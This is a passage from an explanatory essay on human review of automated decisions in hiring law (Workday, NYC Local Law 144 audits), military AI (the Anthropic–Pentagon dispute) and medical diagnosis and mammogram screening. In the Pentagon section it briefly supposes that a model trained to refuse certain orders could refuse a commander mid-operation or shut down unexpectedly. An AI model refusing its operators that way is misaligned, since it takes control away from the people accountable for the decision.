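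Workday argued that it only supplied tools to employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley sue the company as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if his account was right, the software took part in deciding who went forward rather than only applying the employers' criteria by rote. The European court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. That group could be enormous, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period.

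Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their hiring decisions. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. But if the agency argument succeeds at trial, an employer and its supplier could both be liable for rejections that nobody at either company chose.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute over machines carrying out decisions began with Anthropic's contract terms for military use of its model Claude, which prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

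In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "automate selecting and engaging targets" with no human in the loop. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence. But he said that today's AI was not reliable enough for them, and that the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to improve its reliability. He therefore objected to letting the model choose targets now, and left room to change his mind as the technology improved.

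In an interview covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a person to identify it by eye. He considered an automatic response low-risk "because it's in space", and said the military was developing procedures that match the level of autonomy to the risk. He also mentioned a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep.

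The four conditions support Michael's position on the missile. There is no time for a second opinion, the target's identity will not change within 90 seconds, and few friendly objects are likely to be in the way. The laser is a harder case because friendly drones or aircraft may fly near a base, as they did around Patriot batteries in 2003.

The two sides may not have disagreed about the missile. One defence official claimed that Amodei had answered a question about a nuclear missile by saying, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael himself said the company offered exceptions for both the hypersonic missile and a drone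 swarm, but he rejected exceptions as a method because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of their limits. If they did, he was right to refuse, since such a call could use up most of the 90 seconds.

The remaining dispute was over who sets the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A lawyer for AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, said the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered troops and civilians. In a post quoted by DW, the Pentagon's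 spokesman said the Pentagon didn't want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". "Human involvement" could mean approving each target or switching the weapon on, so we can't tell from his statement how far apart the two positions were.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Courts have so far ruled in opposite ways in the two cases that followed.

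On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also examined the Pentagon's fear that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and can't see what the military asks the model. The contract banned autonomous warfare, but there was no technical means of enforcing the ban.

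On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about shutting Claude down by saying that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using AI "trapped in amber". The majority also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

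Their disagreement bears on the fourth condition. The power to stop the machine protects people only if whoever holds it knows the situation and is accountable for the result. A supplier that could halt a weapon without seeing the battlefield would add a new danger. Judge Lin's findings suggest that Anthropic could not stop models already in use, though a model trained to refuse certain orders could still refuse a commander at a critical moment. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could choose targets reliably.

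On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials backed the request, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that date. Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the limits on autonomous firing will depend mostly on the law and the military's own policy, whichever way the court rules.

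## What do hiring audits show about the human part of the decision?

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared its results by race and sex within the past year. The published audits contain some useful information about the software but almost none about the recruiters who use it, even though whether the law applies depends partly on how much those recruiters decide for themselves.

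### Which tools does the law cover?

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to hire an auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. Employers don't have to offer one, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

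The law covers software that helps screen applicants at any point in hiring, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers for employers. An employer that uses software to choose whom to interview therefore needs an audit, even if a panel of people makes the job offer.

But the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rule, it does so only when the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives a ranking tool's score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's own rating 40% therefore needs an audit. Another employer can use the same tool without one if it weights the two equally and never uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

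The second and third situations also count, so an employer can't rule out the law just by saying that its software never decides alone. An employer whose recruiters read only the top 100 CVs also seems to be relying on the score alone for everyone ranked lower. But in practice, employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and applicants can't see how much weight the score received.

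The software's official weight in a decision may also be a poor measure of its real influence. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, people's choices matched a moderately biased AI almost exactly, although they were free to ignore it. Employers would find it harder to avoid the European court's test in the SCHUFA case by rewriting a hiring policy, because that test depends on how strongly the decision actually draws on the score.

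### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If 30 of 100 applicants in one group advance and 20 of 100 in another, the second group's ratio is

(20 / 100) / (30 / 100) = 0.67.

Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a selection method may be discriminatory if it produces a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's rule illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives white men a ratio of 0.47. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

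A ratio of 0.67 can also arise by chance when the groups are small. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With 1,000 in each group and the same ratio, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

For software that scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

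The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the software selects the right people. Suppose each group of 100 includes 40 people who would do the job well, and the software advances 30 from each group. The ratio is a perfect 1. But if all 30 from the first group are good applicants and only 10 from the second are, a good applicant has a 75% chance of advancing in the first group and a 25% chance in the second.

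The figures leave out people who never applied, and the law doesn't cover software that searches for candidates or invites them to apply. If such software shows an advertisement to 800 men and 200 women, and a tenth of each apply, the employer will have 80 male and 20 female applicants. A screening tool that advances half of each group will again have a ratio of 1.

The recruiter's choices can then make the overall result better or worse. If the software advances 30 people from one group and 20 from the other, a recruiter who interviews 15 of each removes the gap. If the software and the recruiter each had a ratio of 0.85, both would pass the four-fifths test, but if they favoured the same group, the ratio for the whole process would be 0.72, which fails. The audit doesn't have to report the two stages separately. One example in the city's rule counts applicants "selected for an interview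 after use of an AEDT" (an automated employment decision tool), and that number could already include a recruiter's choices.

### Few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

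The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters relied on it too little for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that an employer sends only after somebody applies.

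At least 96% of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were above 0.8. There is reason to doubt that fair tools alone explain this. In a companion study, people who conduct such audits said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer has a motive to withhold a low ratio, which could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

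In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, made up of every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of its 116 audits, from 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That looks less favourable than the earlier result but doesn't necessarily contradict it, since a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of each other, an audit with 20 of them would have at least one low ratio 56% of the time. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

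Even the good results are uncertain, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%, and the software selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to another group, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

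Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the most extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28% could have been. The second figure is more realistic, but it still depends on the assumption that people who decline to state their race resemble those who do.

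The audit figures on a company's website may also come mostly from other companies, with different jobs and cut-off scores, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Another 16% of the reports used artificial test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would tend to make any tool look fair.

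### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

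DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants can't tell whether the software ranked them or whether the law covers it.

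DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to look for them, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the agency may act on its own initiative and rarely does. Timko and Schmidt write for a consulting firm that produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick's collection, so the firm would gain business from stricter enforcement.

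The agency's attitude has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. More investigators could find missing and badly done audits, but an employer that really gives the software's score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion would still be exempt.

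Since January 2026, Illinois human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to a legal summary by Cunningham and Witt (2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to measure bias and publish the results but does not prohibit the bias itself.

### Sending matched résumés through a model

Researchers can test hiring software without an employer's records by giving it two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. If the software advances one and rejects the other, qualifications can't be the reason.

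*AgentFairBench* (2026) does this in lending and other fields, using invented profiles whose names suggest different backgrounds. It counts how often changing the name changes the decision. It also compares scores, because a model may advance both applicants but rate one slightly lower, which could matter later if the employer has too many good candidates.

This kind of test can find discrimination that an impact ratio misses. Suppose a model reads 1,000 résumés, each once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. It advances both versions of 250 résumés, only the white-named version of 50, and only the Black-named version of 30. The selection rates are 30% and 28%, so the impact ratio is 0.93, which is close to parity, even though changing only the name changed the decision on 80 résumés.

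Some of those changes may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers should also run each résumé twice under the same name. If 70 of the 1,000 decisions still change, most of the 80 have nothing to do with race, and the remaining evidence of bias is the imbalance between 50 and 30.

Such tests have found bias in real models, including the three that the University of Washington team imitated. But invented résumés may not resemble the ones an employer receives, and a model's preferences in a test don't show how many real people missed out on a job. *AgentFairBench* describes itself as a check before a tool goes into use, not a substitute for an audit of real applicants.

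*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual decisions. Its software uses race or sex only to audit a decision, never to score the applicant. The paper recommends sending suspicious cases to a person instead of reversing them automatically, which is sensible because the detector can also be wrong. But a reviewer who sees the original score may follow it, so hiding the score and asking for a fresh opinion would be better.

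### What would an audit of recruiters measure?

How often recruiters override the software is weak evidence by itself of how well they review its recommendations, though it is the most obvious measure. A recruiter who overrides 1% of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be reading the applications.

Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 software recommendations and overrides 50. A panel then rereads all 1,000 applications without seeing the software's scores and judges 110 of the recommendations wrong. The recruiter corrected 30 of these but also reversed 20 that were right. The override rate is 5%, the recruiter caught 27% of the errors, and the overrides added a net ten correct decisions. A second recruiter who overrode 100 recommendations, correcting 40 errors and reversing 60 good decisions, would look twice as independent by override rate but would end up with 20 fewer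 correct decisions than the software alone.

An employer can't reread everything, but it could reread random samples of the overridden and the accepted recommendations. It needs both, because the 80 errors that the first recruiter missed are all among the accepted ones.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether recruiters ever depart from the software | A low rate fits both good software and careless checking |
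| Time per application | Whether anybody could have read it | People can look at all the evidence and still accept a wrong answer |
| Results of overridden cases | Whether overrides improve decisions | The employer sees the later performance only of people it hires |
| Overrides by race and sex | Whether recruiters reverse the software more often for one group | The numbers may be too small for one recruiter |
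| Test applications with known errors | How many errors recruiters catch | Recruiters may recognise the tests, or the errors may be unusually easy |

Review time is most useful for detecting that nobody checked at all. If a recruiter approved 300 rejections in five minutes, or one second each, nobody read those applications. Two minutes each would be more reassuring but wouldn't prove much, since most of the students misled in the space capsule experiment had looked at the evidence.

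The results of overridden cases are the hardest to obtain. An employer will eventually learn whether a recruiter was right to hire someone the software recommended rejecting, but not whether the recruiter was right to reject someone it recommended. A comparison based only on the people hired would therefore cover only one of these two kinds of override. An employer could partly fill the gap by interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants, using interviewers who don't know who had been rejected or why.

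Local Law 144 requires none of these measurements. Wright and colleagues think a better law would also make employers report results for the process without the software. An applicant who distrusts the tool and asks for a human reviewer cannot know whether the reviewer is more biased than the tool.

### Strikes and patients

Armies and hospitals can observe some kinds of mistake more easily than employers can. Images taken after a strike can show within hours whether the missile destroyed the building it was aimed at, but destroying it doesn't establish that it was the right building. Assessing the decision requires reviewing the intelligence and asking who had checked it, and nobody had finished doing that four months after the strike in Minab.

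An assessment that starts from the damage also leaves out the targets that officers rejected. To judge the human stage, an army would have to record each rejected recommendation and the officer's reason, and find out later whether the officer was right. Without those records, it could learn how often approved strikes went wrong but not whether the officers were improving the software's list.

A hospital has an advantage here because its patients stay under observation. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound and the patient becomes seriously ill, the doctors will usually find out, so the hospital can count the cases the software missed. Correct alarms are harder to count because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop clear signs of sepsis, and the alarm may then look false. Overrides are also hard to judge, because if a doctor ignores an alarm and the patient recovers, the doctor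 may have been right or the patient may have been lucky. The hospital can tell the difference only across a large number of cases.

Hospitals also need to keep measuring after a tool has passed its first tests. The patients may change, the supplier may update the model, and doctors may check less carefully as they get used to the tool. A yearly figure for the software's accuracy would not show that last change, because the software could stay as accurate while doctors caught fewer of its errors.

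### Can assessment replace verification?

Verification protects the person whose case is under review, while assessment mostly protects people whose cases come later. This difference matters more when the employer, hospital or army finds a mistake too late to undo it.

If software screens 500 applicants a week and rejects ten good ones each week, it will have rejected 520 good applicants by the time of an annual audit, and most of the jobs will have gone to others. A weekly sample would find the problem sooner, though perhaps not in the first week. If the employer also holds each week's rejections until somebody has read the sample, it can reconsider the whole batch before anyone misses out on a job. Assessment can then achieve much of what verification would, with far less work than having a recruiter check every rejection.

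Assessment also guards better against bias that shows only across many decisions, as in the University of Washington experiment. Asking recruiters to be more careful with each application would do little to reduce that bias.

Neither argument applies to a strike. An assessment can't help people who are already dead, however quickly it arrives, and any errors in a target list may share no pattern. Medicine is an intermediate case. If a drug acts slowly, a hospital can review a week of prescription renewals afterward and call back the patients who got the wrong drug, but it needs to check a large dose of a fast-acting drug before giving it.

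So assessment can replace much of verification in hiring if it happens often and the employer reopens the cases it got wrong. Local Law 144 requires an audit once a year, lets the employer rely partly on other companies' data, and doesn't require any specific action when the results are bad.

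## When would the result be better with no person at a stage?

In the example of the two recruiters, the one with more overrides made fewer correct decisions than the software would have made alone. The employer could retrain that recruiter or remove people from the stage. The evidence for removing people has grown quickly, especially in medicine. It is strongest where other people remain, as when software replaces the second of two radiologists who read a mammogram, and much weaker for removing the last person from a decision.

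### The override formula

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, reversing a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and reversing a right one always gives the wrong answer. Let *r* be the share of cases in which people override the software, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. The overrides correct a share *r* × *q* of all decisions and spoil a share *r* × (1 − *q*), so

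change in accuracy = *r* × *q* − *r* × (1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1)

The recruiter who did worse than the software made 100 overrides in 1,000 decisions, 40 of them right, so *r* is 10% and *q* is 40%. The change in accuracy is 0.1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02, a loss of two percentage points. With *q* at 60%, the employer would gain two points, and at 50% the reviews would make no difference. People therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right.

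A person can improve the result without being more accurate than the software overall. Suppose software makes the right decision in 95% of cases and a doctor working alone does so in 85%. If the doctor's opinion always prevails, accuracy drops to 85%. But suppose the doctor overrides the software only when a patient mentions something the software didn't have. If that happens in 2% of cases, and the doctor is right in 70% of those and the software in the other 30%, accuracy rises to 95.8%.

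It gets harder for a doctor to improve on software by overriding it as the software becomes more accurate. If the software is right 99% of the time, a doctor who overrides 3% of its decisions can be right in at most a third of those overrides, because only 1% of the decisions were wrong. Even if the doctor caught every error, the other overrides would lower accuracy from 99% to 98%.

With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. People therefore improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

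### Evidence from before the current models

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Combining them tended to improve on both when people had outperformed the AI, but when the AI had outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI alone. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made a decision, such as a diagnosis, rather than created something.

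A hospital that compares its doctors with and without AI could therefore see an improvement without learning that AI alone would have done better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where AI does better alone may be more common now.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one hired people who left sooner.

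A manager might accept shorter tenure in exchange for better work, but the researchers found no sign of this where they had data on output. They concluded that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes. The finding is about averages, so some managers may have made good exceptions, and a firm that banned exceptions would lose those too. Limiting the number of exceptions might work better, since managers would have to save them for the applicants they felt surest about.

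### Diagnosis from scratch

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the strongest recent case of AI outperforming doctors at a whole sequence of tasks. A language model simulates a panel of medical experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Like a doctor, it has to find the relevant facts itself, whereas earlier systems typically received all the symptoms and test results at once (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

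EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

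These scores come from the AI and the physicians working separately, so they don't give *q*. As a rough estimate, if their errors on the difficult cases were unrelated, the physician would be right and the AI wrong about 6% of the time, and the AI would be right and the physician wrong about 53% of the time. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would then do harm almost nine times as often as good.

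Doctors would do better in a real hospital than they did in the study, because a generalist with a baffling patient can call a specialist, and the study included no specialist teams. The study also used simulated cases, so it couldn't measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a test with a Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. If the researchers also establish which assessment was right whenever the two differ, hospitals will have a much better idea of *q*.

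Some doctors already argue that once AI is consistently better than they are at a task, having them correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay making this argument in the medical journal *JAMA*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. The essay cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. In Everett's trial, too, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of physicians who used it.

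One of the essay's examples is a 2023 trial of people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56. Physicians see each patient only occasionally, so some of that gain may come from the AI being available every day.

Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the argument, because one runs the health company Curai and the other invests in Curai and OpenAI. They also concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians still matched or beat the AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with unusual features.

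### Mammograms with fewer readers

Breast screening provides better evidence because the patients are real and the trials are large. Screening programmes across Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI decided which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one, and helped radiologists detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared this with standard double reading in almost 106,000 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

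The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced them, but it rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. It also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

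In a British trial, AI replaced the second reader with equivalent results and cut human reading by 46%. But *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) points out that a radiologist remained accountable throughout both this trial and another. The trials support removing one of two readers and provide little evidence about removing both.

A third trial, AITIC, removed both readers from the low-risk scans. According to the summary in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, radiologists double-read the mammograms of 31,301 women as usual. In parallel, the researchers tested a procedure in which AI classified low-risk scans as normal and radiologists read only the rest, with its help. This procedure needed 63.6% less work. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the procedure found about 15% more cancers and recalled nearly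 15% more women for further tests.

The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so the extra recalls were no more wasteful than the usual ones. The double reading also let the researchers find cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared. It couldn't reveal cancers that both procedures missed, which only appear later, as interval cancers.

### Interviews by AI, decisions by people

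AI can also gather the information while a person makes the decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested this with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The main results compare the 53,660 applications randomly assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

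Interviews by AI increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had not expected the AI to do better. Since the last two rose by almost the same proportion, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those interviewed by humans. The extra hiring therefore caused no apparent fall in quality over that period.

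eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them. The longer reviews may have contributed to the better results, if recruiters paid more attention to what applicants had said. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

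This experiment shows that conversation with candidates may be easier to automate than the judgment that follows, even though many employers might consider the conversation the most important part of hiring to keep human. It is less clear whether this holds for a job with one vacancy, where an employer can't respond to better interviews by making more offers. The experiment also can't show whether AI would have made better hiring decisions, because people made all of them.

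### Selective routing

In selective routing, software decides the clear cases and sends the rest to people. AITIC's second procedure worked this way, and hospitals in the European Union can now buy software that does the same. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received certification for AI that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads every scan that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

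The difficult part is setting the cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a scan shows a cancer, *d* the chance that a radiologist would find it, *M* the harm of missing it, and *K* the cost of a reading, including the risk of recalling a healthy woman. A reading is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *M* > *K*, which is the same as *p* > *K* / (*d* × *M*).

Suppose missing one cancer is as bad as losing the time radiologists spend on 10,000 readings. If radiologists would find half of the cancers among the scans that look clear to the AI, they should read any scan with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of cancer. If they would find only a tenth, the cut-off rises to 1 in 1,000, because the AI's errors matter less when people would have made the same ones. A shortage of radiologists raises *K*, because reading clear scans takes time away from difficult ones.

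A cut-off can also look safer than it is when it is tested on the same data used to choose it. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports that radiologists could have skipped the 43.8% of scans with the lowest scores without missing a cancer. But the researchers set the cut-off at the lowest score of any scan with cancer, which guaranteed a perfect result on those scans, and a cancer in a new scan might score lower. They describe the analysis as retrospective and not yet validated in clinics.

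A hospital should therefore test the cut-off on new scans and count the cancers among them, since only scans with cancer can show how often the AI misses one. If the AI clears none of the 100 cancers in a test, it could still be missing up to about 3% of cancers.

Software can also divide a single case between AI and a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) worked out which parts of an evaluation to send to a person after AI has scored them all. For each part, they multiply how much human opinion varies in ways the AI score doesn't predict by how strongly that variation affects the final result.

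The size of the disagreement between people and AI is a poor guide to whether a stage needs a person. If software rates every applicant's technical answers ten points too high but ranks the applicants as a recruiter would, the employer can subtract ten points and needs no human rating. If the software gives nearly everyone a seven for teamwork while recruiters' ratings vary widely, a person should assess teamwork, provided it matters for the job.

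Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. Human opinions on three of ten aspects, together with the AI's scores, predicted a paper's average review score about as well as human opinions on all ten. The researchers had to use a language model to extract the human opinions from written reviews, so they expect the method to do somewhat worse when people give separate ratings.

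### Rare failures and changed conditions

The main objection to removing people is that an AI's average accuracy can be excellent while its few errors are disastrous. Vara estimates that about 97% of mammograms are normal, so an AI that called every mammogram normal would be right about 97% of the time and miss every cancer. The override formula has the same weakness as average accuracy because it counts all errors equally.

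Weighting errors by their harm can reverse the answer. With *q* at 40%, people still do more good than harm if the average error they correct is more than 1.5 times as bad as the average error they introduce. If a missed cancer is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a radiologist who recalls women the AI has cleared could be right only one time in ten and still do more good than harm.

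M3 Global Research cites a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions alone. MAI-DxO may do this less often because it keeps revising its diagnosis as evidence arrives.

The reply holds only if people catch the rare failures. They often miss them, even when the software signals low confidence, and a failure that follows hundreds of correct results may be even harder to notice. Before keeping a reviewer to guard against disasters, a hospital should test that reviewer on cases where the AI is disastrously wrong.

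A new scanner can raise the software's failure rate past the break-even point for automation. The *JAMA* essay uses chess to suggest where medicine may be heading, since by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But chess is a limited guide because its rules stay the same, while the conditions in which medical software works can change.

People can notice such a change without reviewing every case. Suppose the AI at a clinic usually sends radiologists 40% of each day's 200 scans, or about 80, but sends only 25%, or about 50, after the clinic installs a new scanner. That drop is far larger than chance would normally explain, so a manager could spot the problem on the first day without reading any scans. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Vara's certification relies on this kind of monitoring, which sets a cut-off for each clinic and tracks changes in its equipment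 and results.

Monitoring how many scans the AI sends each day misses a fault that leaves the number unchanged, such as sending the wrong 80. Reading a sample of the cleared scans would reveal such a fault slowly, because at one cancer in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. The clinic would learn more by running the AI on scans of known cancers from the new machine, once it had enough of them.

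### Losing and gaining skill

A person can be good at checking an AI when it arrives and worse a few months later. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using such a system for some procedures. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

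These were experienced doctors, and the drop came within about three months. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it. The study gives serious reason to worry about loss of skill, though a randomised trial is needed to confirm the result.

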